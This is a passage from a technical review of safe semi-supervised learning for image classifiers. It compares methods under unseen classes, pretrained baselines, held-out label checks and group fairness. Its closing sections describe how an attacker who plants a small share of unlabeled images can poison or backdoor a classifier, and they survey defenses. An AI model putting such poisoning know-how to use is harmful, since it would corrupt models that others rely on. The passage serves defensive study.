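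The claim that FlexMatch has good local robustness has weaker support. He and colleagues cite the figures 0.166 and 0.208 for it, but their tables list these under a different measure, the total distance of a method's accuracies from their mean. On CIFAR-10, FlexMatch's accuracy fell by more than 13 points between the first and last conditions.

The fixed-size design is still useful because, as He and colleagues note, people often have an unlabeled set of a given size and don't know what it contains. It measures the combined effect of fewer useful images and more irrelevant ones, which is relevant to someone choosing between two collections of 20,000 images. Someone deciding whether to filter a collection needs RE-SSL's comparison instead.

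### Why FixMatch fails here and succeeds elsewhere

In *CaliMatch*, FixMatch beat the labeled-only baseline on CIFAR-10 by 11 points at 30% mismatch and by almost 9 at 60%. In RE-SSL, FixMatch scored half a point below the baseline even when there were no unseen classes. The two experiments differ in many ways.

| | RE-SSL | CaliMatch |
|---|---|---|
| Seen classes | Airplane, car, bird, cat, deer | Six animals |
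| Labels | 100 | 2,400 |
| Unlabeled images of seen classes | 5,000 | 14,000 or 8,000 |
| Unlabeled images of unseen classes | 0 to 25,000 | 6,000 or 12,000 |
| Network | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet 28-2 |
| Choice of settings | No tuning described | Validation accuracy or earlier studies |
| Labeled-only accuracy | 61.7% | 77.0% |

Of the differences, the number of labels has the best evidence behind it. Saito and colleagues varied it while keeping the network, classes and training settings the same. FixMatch went from 7.5 points below the baseline with 50 labels per class to 3.7 points above it with 400. RE-SSL used about 20 labels per class, and CaliMatch used 400.

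But scarce labels don't fully explain the result. In Kong and colleagues' tests, FixMatch beat the baseline by a wide margin with only 25 labels per class. In RE-SSL, FlexMatch and FreeMatch beat the baseline by more than 14 points before any unseen classes were present. He and colleagues attribute FixMatch's sensitivity to unseen classes to its fixed threshold. The threshold may also explain FixMatch's poor result without unseen classes, but they did not test other thresholds for FixMatch.

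The network alone doesn't account for the result either. *Realistic Evaluation of Semi-supervised Learning Algorithms in Open Environments* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used ResNet-50 and the same toolkit, LAMDA-SSL. Without unseen classes, its FixMatch reached 70.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 64.3% for its baseline. The network can still matter in combination with other settings. In the CaliMatch experiments, for example, OpenMatch fell below the baseline after a switch to DenseNet-121.

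In RE-SSL, FixMatch did better with more unlabeled images of seen classes but still fell below the baseline. It reached 60.3% with 25,000 of these images and the smaller set of unseen-class images.

The different class splits might make FixMatch decline faster in RE-SSL than in CaliMatch. RE-SSL puts similar classes, such as cars and trucks or cats and dogs, on opposite sides of the split between seen and unseen classes, whereas CaliMatch separates animals from vehicles. No experiment isolates the effect of the split, and the effect of tuning is also untested. The split could not explain a poor result when there are no unseen classes.

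RE-SSL's high baseline may be part of the explanation, because it would leave less for unlabeled data to add. The baseline reached 61.7% accuracy with about 20 labels per class, while Kong and colleagues' baseline reached 34.5% with 25. RE-SSL's five classes may be easier to distinguish than six animals, or its network may have started from pretrained weights.

### A wider test of open environments

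Jia and colleagues studied three kinds of difference between labeled and unlabeled data: unseen classes, missing features (such as color) and inputs from another source. They kept the total number of unlabeled examples fixed, so their results on unseen classes have the confound that RE-SSL removes. But they report each method's average and lowest accuracy across six levels of mismatch, so the methods are easy to compare with a baseline. The table shows their results for unseen classes on CIFAR-10.

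| Method | No unseen classes | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled only | 64.3% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| Pseudo-labels | 70.8% | 69.2% | 67.6% |
| FixMatch | 70.5% | 60.8% | 47.9% |
| FreeMatch | 81.5% | 73.3% | 64.0% |
| MTCF | 79.8% | 74.7% | 68.1% |
| UASD | 64.1% | 64.4% | 64.1% |
| CAFA | 67.4% | 67.5% | 67.2% |
| Fix-A-Step | 75.7% | 68.1% | 51.7% |

Of the 14 semi-supervised methods, only two averaged below the baseline, but nine fell below it at some level of mismatch. MTCF and CAFA stayed above it at every level, as they did in RE-SSL's test on CIFAR-10. UASD again stayed within a fraction of a point of the baseline.

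Jia and colleagues found that methods designed for robustness often did no better than ordinary ones. Fix-A-Step's accuracy fell by an average of 19.7 points between consistent data and its worst condition, more than FixMatch's 16.4. Missing features and unseen classes did more damage than inputs from another source. In some cases, inconsistent unlabeled data improved accuracy.

### Fix-A-Step: dropping conflicting gradients

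Fix-A-Step, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses unlabeled data without trying to identify unseen classes. As He and colleagues describe it, the method compares the gradients of the labeled and unlabeled losses and discards the unlabeled loss when the gradients conflict. It also uses MixUp, which blends two images and their labels, so an image that is 70% cat and 30% deer gets a label with the same proportions.

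Fix-A-Step tests for conflict using the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. With a labeled gradient of (1, 0) and an unlabeled gradient of (−0.4, 0.3), the cosine is −0.8, so Fix-A-Step takes only the labeled step. GGR would keep the harmless part, (0, 0.3). If another image in the same batch contributes (0.5, 0.2), the combined unlabeled gradient is (0.1, 0.5). Its cosine with the labeled gradient is positive, so both images now influence training. A harmful image can therefore pass the test when useful images in the same batch make the cosine positive.

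Fix-A-Step needs no outlier head or second network, but it must compute the two gradients separately. The extra time may be modest, as it was for GGR, which makes a similar comparison. Unreliability is a bigger drawback. On CIFAR-100, Fix-A-Step started 2.6 points above RE-SSL's baseline and ended 18 points below it. Like DS3L, it relies on the gradient from a few labels, which poorly predicts what helps on new images.

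### CAFA: aligning features

In 2021, Huang and colleagues (a different Huang) introduced CAFA for cases where the unlabeled data may contain other classes, look different, or both. CAFA scores labeled and unlabeled examples by how likely they are to belong to a class found in both sets. It then uses domain adaptation, which trains the encoder to produce similar features for data from different sources. If the labeled horses are photographs and the unlabeled ones are drawings, the classifier is meant to recognize both.

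CAFA needs the scores because aligning everything would also pull trucks toward the animals. It can therefore make the same kind of mistake as a filter. It also adds scoring and alignment steps to training, and settings to control them.

CAFA builds on the Pi-Model, a simple form of consistency regularization. In RE-SSL's main test, the Pi-Model's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 63.0% as unseen classes increased from none to the most tested, while CAFA's fell from 65.2% to 64.0%. CAFA was therefore 1.5 points less accurate than the Pi-Model without unseen classes, but 1 point more accurate with the most. On CIFAR-100, CAFA was 0.2 points above the baseline without unseen classes and 1 point below it with the most.

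### Learning from unseen classes

The clearest benefit in RE-SSL comes from open-world semi-supervised learning methods, which also have to sort images of unseen classes into new groups. He and colleagues tested two such methods, ORCA and SORL, on CIFAR-10 with 100 labels. The table gives accuracy on the seen classes.

| Method | 5,000 unseen-class images | 15,000 | 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 51.2% | 61.6% | 68.2% |
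| SORL | 50.2% | 65.1% | 72.9% |

These methods don't have to label a truck as "horse" or "car", so more truck images can help the model learn the boundaries of the seen classes. However, every condition in the test included unseen classes, and with only 5,000 unseen-class images, both methods scored well below the labeled-only classifier's 61.7%.

*SSB* and *AuxMix* also use such images in ordinary classification. Banitalebi-Dehkordi and colleagues report that AuxMix improved on existing semi-supervised methods by 5% when all the unlabeled images came from TinyImageNet.

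Detecting unseen classes more accurately may do little to improve accuracy on the seen classes. In the CaliMatch experiments on CIFAR-10 at 60% mismatch, OpenMatch detected unseen classes with an F1 score of 0.881, compared with 0.140 for a detector that used FixMatch's confidence. Yet OpenMatch's accuracy on the seen classes was only 0.7 points higher than FixMatch's.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Robust Semi-supervised Learning by Wisely Leveraging Open-set Data* against using the whole unlabeled set, because some of it can harm the model even when the method includes an outlier detector. FixMatch's results with single classes fit this view. A filter that removed every unseen-class image would have prevented the harm from the frog images, but it would also have removed the truck images.

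## Pretrained baselines and checks on held-out labels

A guarantee of never doing worse than the labeled-only baseline is of little use if the baseline is poor. Researchers can often improve a baseline without unlabeled data by tuning its settings, choosing a better network or starting from a network pretrained on other data. A method that looked safe may then do worse than the improved baseline.

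### Tuned baselines and transfer learning

Oliver and colleagues also tested how much of the reported benefit of unlabeled data came from comparing against poorly tuned baselines. Two earlier papers had reported accuracies up to 15 percentage points apart for what was supposedly the same labeled-only network. Oliver and colleagues therefore gave the baseline and every semi-supervised method 1,000 tuning trials each.

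This made the benefit look much smaller. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, an earlier paper had reported that the Pi-Model cut the error from 34.85% to 12.36%, a gain of about 22 points. In the new comparison, it cut the error from 20.26% to 16.37%, a gain of about 4 points. Tuning the baseline explains only part of this change, because the networks also differed and the Pi-Model itself did worse than before.

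Oliver and colleagues also trained a larger, more strongly regularized network on the 4,000 labels alone. Its error was 13.4%, close to the 13.13% of the best semi-supervised method on the smaller network. They acknowledge that comparing methods across different networks is unfair, but the result shows that a better network can help about as much as 41,000 unlabeled images.

Transfer learning did even better. The smaller network was first trained on ImageNet, a large labeled collection of photographs, and then fine-tuned (trained further) on the 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels. Its error was 12.09%, lower than that of any semi-supervised method on the same network. The error was 12.91% when the 252 ImageNet classes that resembled CIFAR-10 classes were removed before training. Transfer learning depends on having related data, and it did not give convincing results on images of house numbers.

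Semi-supervised methods soon overtook this baseline. *RealMix* (Nair, Fuentes Alonso and Beltramelli, 2019) reached 9.79% error on CIFAR-10 with only 250 labels and no pretraining. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet lowered the error to 8.48%, so the two approaches can complement each other. But pretrained networks have also improved greatly since then.

### Foundation models with a few labels

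A vision foundation model is a large network pretrained on millions of images or more. Examples include CLIP and DINOv2, the second of which learned from images alone. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) asked whether semi-supervised methods still help when training starts from such a model.

The usual benchmarks had become too easy to be useful here. Training just one new output layer on DINOv2's features gave 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose six harder tasks. Four involved recognizing textures, scenes, types of land in satellite images, and stages of eye disease, and the other two involved counting objects and judging distances in driving scenes. They tested each task with two label counts, which ranged from 1 to 80 labels per class across the tasks, for a total of 12 settings.

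The study compared fine-tuning on labels alone with FixMatch, FlexMatch, SoftMatch and FineSSL, which was designed for foundation models. Each approach either updated all of the model's weights or used LoRA or AdaptFormer, which leave most of the model unchanged. LoRA keeps a weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 768 × 768 matrix and thin matrices of width 4, training adjusts 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. AdaptFormer inserts small trainable layers.

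The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over the 12 settings.

| Model and fine-tuning | Labels only | FixMatch | FlexMatch | SoftMatch | FineSSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all weights | 47.4 | 43.7 | 45.3 | 46.3 | 19.5 |
| CLIP, LoRA | 55.7 | 53.7 | 56.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 |
| CLIP, AdaptFormer | 55.5 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 56.3 | 51.6 |
| DINOv2, all weights | 43.5 | 38.3 | 37.5 | 40.1 | 23.9 |
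| DINOv2, LoRA | 56.0 | 47.6 | 48.6 | 50.2 | 49.8 |
| DINOv2, AdaptFormer | 51.6 | 47.7 | 47.8 | 48.5 | 46.8 |

Training on labeled data alone gave the higher average in 21 of the 24 comparisons. The unlabeled images came from the same datasets as the labeled ones, so unseen classes cannot explain why semi-supervised training did worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noisy pseudo-labels may damage what the model learned in pretraining when semi-supervised training updates all the weights.

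The averages don't show how much results differed between tasks. With LoRA or AdaptFormer, training on labeled data alone did better in 110 of the 192 comparisons, worse in 81 and equally well in one. On the satellite images with two labels per class, every semi-supervised method beat this baseline, and in the best case accuracy rose from 63.1% to 87.4%. On the driving scenes with five labels per class, every semi-supervised method did worse than the baseline. In the worst case, FixMatch lowered accuracy from 46.7% to 14.8%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among the four classes.

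The comparison also somewhat favored the labeled-only baseline. Zhang and colleagues tried several kinds of image alteration and regularization and several adapter sizes for the labeled-only models, and trained them for more epochs, but varied only the learning rate for the semi-supervised methods. On the driving scenes with ten labels per class, DINOv2 with LoRA reached 71.7% from labels alone in the main comparison. With LoRA's size fixed at the one used for the other methods, it reached 54.0%, still well above SoftMatch's 27.9%.

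SoftMatch reduced accuracy even when training started from a good labeled-only model. Zhang and colleagues used it to continue training DINOv2 models already fine-tuned on labeled data, and accuracy fell by 1.0 to 4.9 points on all three tasks they tried.

### Newer ways to use unlabeled data

Zhang and colleagues propose a simpler procedure in which unlabeled images did help. Using only the labeled images, they fine-tuned CLIP and DINOv2, each with LoRA and separately with AdaptFormer, which gave four models. Each model predicted a class for every unlabeled image, and they combined the four predictions into a soft label. If three models predict "forest" and one predicts "river", the label is 75% forest and 25% river. They then trained a fresh copy of CLIP or DINOv2 on these soft labels, without discarding any images.

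Training on pseudo-labels combined from four models raised average accuracy over the matching labeled-only models by 4.8 to 9.8 points with LoRA or AdaptFormer. It still fell below them in 7 of 48 individual settings, by up to 8 points. Part of the gain may come from combining four models, since a vote among labeled-only models is a stronger baseline that needs no unlabeled training data. The main comparison doesn't include that vote. When a single model supplied the pseudo-labels, the average accuracy of DINOv2 with LoRA fell from 56.0% to 52.9%.

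A method from August 2026 tries to limit the damage from wrong pseudo-labels instead. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation*, argue that a single LoRA adapter has too little capacity to absorb both good and bad pseudo-labels without interference. Their method, TriNoL, trains three adapters on a frozen foundation model and sends each unlabeled image to one of them according to confidence:

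- The first adapter trains on the labeled images and treats high-confidence predictions as true labels.
- The second trains on images of medium confidence, using the predicted probabilities as soft targets.
- The third trains on low-confidence images and learns to give less probability to the predicted class.

New images go only through the first adapter, so the second and third groups can affect the final classifier only through the output layer that all three adapters share. This limits the influence of doubtful images. But the sorting still relies on confidence, so an image of a truck that the model confidently classifies as a horse would go to the first adapter and train it as a horse.

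### Keeping the better of two models

The simplest safeguard, which works with any semi-supervised method, is to train both the method and a labeled-only baseline, test them on held-out labeled examples, and keep the better one. This requires no assumptions about clusters, pseudo-labels or unseen classes, but it does require enough held-out examples that resemble the data the classifier will run on.

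Oliver and colleagues noticed that researchers often had far more validation labels than anyone would have in practice. On the house-number dataset, many papers trained on 1,000 labels but tuned their methods on about 7,000 others. Someone with 8,000 labels would train on most of them.

Hoeffding's inequality gives an estimate of how many labels are needed to measure an error rate. With n labeled examples, the chance that the measured error differs from the true error by p or more is at most 2·exp(−2np²). Being 95% confident that the difference is less than one percentage point therefore takes about 18,400 examples. This figure is cautious because the inequality holds for any error rate. If the true error is near 15%, about 4,900 examples are enough.

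Choosing between two models needs fewer labels because both can classify the same examples. Only examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. If the models differ in this way on 10% of examples, and the semi-supervised model's true accuracy is 2 percentage points higher, then it alone is right on 6% of examples and the baseline alone is right on 4%.

Each held-out example scores +1 if only the semi-supervised model is right, −1 if only the baseline is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.02, and its variance per example is 0.10 − 0.02² = 0.0996. For a two-sided test at the 5% level to detect the difference 80% of the time, the gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). This gives

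n ≈ 2.8² × 0.0996 / 0.02² ≈ 1,950

If each model were tested on its own set of examples, and the accuracies were 80% and 82%, each set would need about 6,000 examples. The next table applies the same formula to other cases.

| True gap | Models differ on 10% of examples | Models differ on 20% of examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,800 labels | 15,700 labels |
| 2 points | 1,950 labels | 3,900 labels |
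| 5 points | 310 labels | 620 labels |

Benchmarks for semi-supervised learning often use far fewer labels than checking for a 2-point gap would take. RE-SSL trained on 100 labels for CIFAR-10, and the check would take almost 20 times as many.

With 100 held-out labels, the models in the example would differ on about ten, and the expected split would be six to four in favor of the better model. A sign test on ten such examples needs a split of at least nine to one to be significant at the 5% level. Keeping the model with the higher score would select the worse one about one time in five, and the two would tie about one time in ten.

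Oliver and colleagues found the same difficulty in practice. They used validation sets of different sizes to compare methods trained with 1,000 labels. They could tell some of the methods apart with 1,000 validation images but not with 100, even when they measured the difference between two methods on the same images.

A more cautious rule is to keep the baseline unless the semi-supervised model is significantly better. If the semi-supervised model is no better, the test will wrongly select it in at most about 2.5% of cases. But with 100 held-out labels, this rule almost always returns the baseline, so the unlabeled data rarely help. S4VM's caution similarly limits how much it gains from unlabeled data.

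A check on a few held-out labels is much better at catching severe failures than mild ones. In RE-SSL, FixMatch ended 25 points below the baseline when all the unseen-class images were added. If the two models differed on 45% of images, about 50 labels would be enough to detect a gap that large.

### What the check costs

Labels held out for a check can't be used for training, and losing them can do more harm than the check prevents. In Saito and colleagues' tests on six animal classes, training on labeled data alone gave an error of 30.5% with 600 labels and 35.7% with 300. Holding out half of the 600 labels would raise that baseline's error by about 5 points, and the 300 held-out labels would still be too few to detect a 2-point gap reliably.

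After choosing a method, the practitioner can retrain it on all the labels. This returns the held-out labels to the training data but leaves none to test the final model. The result of the comparison may also change with the number of labels, as it did for FixMatch in the same tests.

Cross-validation uses each label for both training and testing. Five-fold cross-validation splits the labels into five parts and trains both methods five times, leaving out a different part for testing each time. That takes ten training runs instead of two, and Oliver and colleagues warn that the comparison may still be too noisy. The five training sets also overlap, so the results are not independent, and an ordinary significance test can overstate the evidence for a difference.

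Training both models once doubles the computation only if they require equal amounts. In the *CaliMatch* measurements, a labeled-only step took two thirds of the computation of a FixMatch step and half that of an OpenMatch step. For the same number of steps, adding the baseline would therefore increase total computation by about 67% for FixMatch and 50% for OpenMatch. Both increases are smaller than DS3L's threefold training time.

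The check is unreliable if the same held-out labels are used to tune the semi-supervised method. If ten settings and the baseline are equally accurate, and any two of these models differ in correctness on 10% of examples, the best of the ten will beat the baseline on 100 held-out labels by about 3 percentage points on average, by chance. A fair check needs a second held-out set or a way to tune without labels.

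Zhang and colleagues scored each hyperparameter setting on unlabeled validation images by seven measures, such as how well the model's predictions matched clusters in its features, and chose the setting with the best average rank. Its test accuracy differed from that of the best setting by 2.6 points on average, compared with 8.9 points for a random choice. Two of the measures did poorly on their own, with average gaps of 7.9 and 12.0 points. The procedure can save labels during tuning, but an average gap of 2.6 points is too large to tell whether a method is slightly better or worse than its baseline.

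### Groups that lose while the average rises

A higher average can hide losses in part of the data. If 90% of examples come from a group whose accuracy rises by 3 points and the rest from a group whose accuracy falls by 7, the average still rises by 2. The modified FixMatch in the DeSSL experiments raised average accuracy on CIFAR-100 but lowered accuracy on the worst class.

Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, studied this effect across classes and demographic groups. They measure how much a group gains with the benefit ratio:

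(semi-supervised accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (ideal accuracy − baseline accuracy)

The ideal accuracy is what the model would reach if all the unlabeled examples had their true labels. If a group's accuracy is 60% for the baseline, 75% with semi-supervised learning and 90% in the ideal case, its benefit ratio is 0.5. A negative ratio means that the unlabeled data lowered the group's accuracy.

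In image and text classification, groups with higher baseline accuracy tended to have higher benefit ratios. Their pseudo-labels are more often correct, so training on those labels helps more. When a group's baseline accuracy is low, many of its pseudo-labels are wrong, and consistency regularization trains the model to repeat those mistakes on altered copies of the same examples.

Zhu and colleagues analyzed a simplified case in which a model trains on the labels, assigns pseudo-labels once and then trains on everything. They compared upper bounds on a group's error with and without the unlabeled data. With N_L labeled examples from the group, N examples in total and a probability of at least 1 − δ that each bound holds, the bound with the unlabeled data is the higher one if the share of wrong labels among all the group's examples exceeds

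√(2 ln(4/δ)/N_L) − √(2 ln(4/δ)/N)

For a group with 100 labeled and 9,900 unlabeled examples and δ = 0.05, this threshold is about 0.27, so the analysis predicts harm if the baseline gets more than about 27% of the group wrong. Comparing upper bounds illustrates the tradeoff between more examples and more wrong labels, but it doesn't prove that the actual errors will follow the same order.

They also tested a classifier that detects toxic online comments. They grouped the comments by toxicity and by the race mentioned, and measured the benefit ratio for each group.

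| Training data | Groups with a negative ratio | Lowest ratio | Standard deviation between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 labels, unbalanced | 3 of 8 | −14% | 19% |
| 400 labels, labeled data balanced | 2 of 8 | −11% | 17% |
| 400 labels, all data balanced | 1 of 8 | −7% | 15% |
| 800 labels, all data balanced | 0 of 8 | 4% | 8% |

Balancing the groups reduced the inequality, and doubling the number of labels reduced it further. However, balancing unlabeled data requires knowing each example's group, and balancing by toxicity requires toxicity labels, which unlabeled data lacks.

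Checking each group separately takes many more labels. If each of eight groups needs 1,950 held-out labels, the total is 15,600. If one group makes up 5% of the data and the examples are chosen at random, getting 1,950 labels from that group requires labeling about 39,000 examples. Testing many groups also increases the chance of a false alarm in at least one.

### Planted examples

People can also tamper with unlabeled data. Developers often collect it from the internet without reviewing it, since careful review would cancel much of the savings from not labeling it. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) showed that an attacker who supplied as little as 0.1% of the unlabeled images could make a classifier assign a particular image to a wrong class the attacker chose. A comparable attack on correctly labeled training data had required control of 1% of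 the dataset.

The attack exploits the way semi-supervised learning spreads labels. A model first learns the labeled examples, then becomes confident about similar unlabeled ones, and later about examples similar to those. Planted images can steer this process so that the model mislabels one target. More accurate methods were more vulnerable. The attack never succeeded against Mean Teacher, which had an error of about 50% in these tests, but it worked easily against FixMatch. Carlini also found that models were easier to poison when they started from weights the attacker knew, a concern for anyone building on a public pretrained model.

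A check on held-out labels will normally miss such an attack, because the attack changes the prediction for only one chosen image. An outlier filter may also miss it, because planted images can resemble a seen class closely enough to get a confident prediction. This kind of attack can't affect the labeled-only baseline, which never trains on the unlabeled data.

A backdoor attack has a wider effect. It teaches the model to predict one class whenever an image contains a hidden pattern, while predictions on other images stay normal. *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (2024) cites an earlier attack that succeeded 97% of the time after poisoning 0.2% of the data, without access to any labels. In the most effective attacks of this kind, the planted images belong to the class that the attacker wants the model to predict, so an outlier detector would be correct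 to accept them as members of that class.

### Defenses against planted examples

Carlini's main defense tracks how the model's predictions change during training. Many images influence the prediction for an ordinary unlabeled image, but the planted images mostly influence each other, so the changes in their predictions are closely linked. The defense records every prediction after each epoch and removes images whose changes follow those of only a few others. It separated planted from ordinary images perfectly in every task tested. When an attack failed to change the target's class, the defense still found all the planted images but also flagged 0.1% of the ordinary ones.

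The defense requires a second training run on the cleaned data, which doubles the training time. The ordinary images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of one another, and removing them did not noticeably reduce accuracy. Carlini expects future attacks will probably defeat this defense.

*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defends against backdoors with three changes to training. It blurs the images slightly to weaken hidden patterns, starts by teaching the model which classes an unlabeled image does not belong to, and later blends unlabeled images with labeled ones so that a pattern no longer points to a single class. The table shows the effect on FixMatch under one of the strongest attacks, with 0.2% of the data poisoned. An attack succeeds when the hidden pattern makes the model predict the attacker's class.

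| Dataset | Normal accuracy: FixMatch | Normal accuracy: with defense | Attack success: FixMatch | Attack success: with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2% | 93.4% | 93.8% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.1% | 65.4% | 91.8% | 3.2% |

FixMatch has an accuracy of 94.2% even though the attack works almost every time, so measuring accuracy doesn't reveal the attack. The defense is effective, but on CIFAR-100 it lowers normal accuracy by almost 6 points, which could bring a method below its labeled-only baseline. The paper doesn't compare against that baseline. Four defenses designed for fully labeled data did much worse against the same attack on CIFAR-10, where the attack still succeeded 60% to 93% of the time. Such defenses usually need more labeled data than semi-supervised learning provides.

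Wang and colleagues point out that work on safe semi-supervised learning deals with unseen classes and shifted data but leaves out poisoned data. The theorems for S4VM, DeSSL and DS3L concern total accuracy, the variance of an estimate and training loss, respectively. None would rule out a classifier that does better than the baseline overall but misclassifies the one image an attacker chose.
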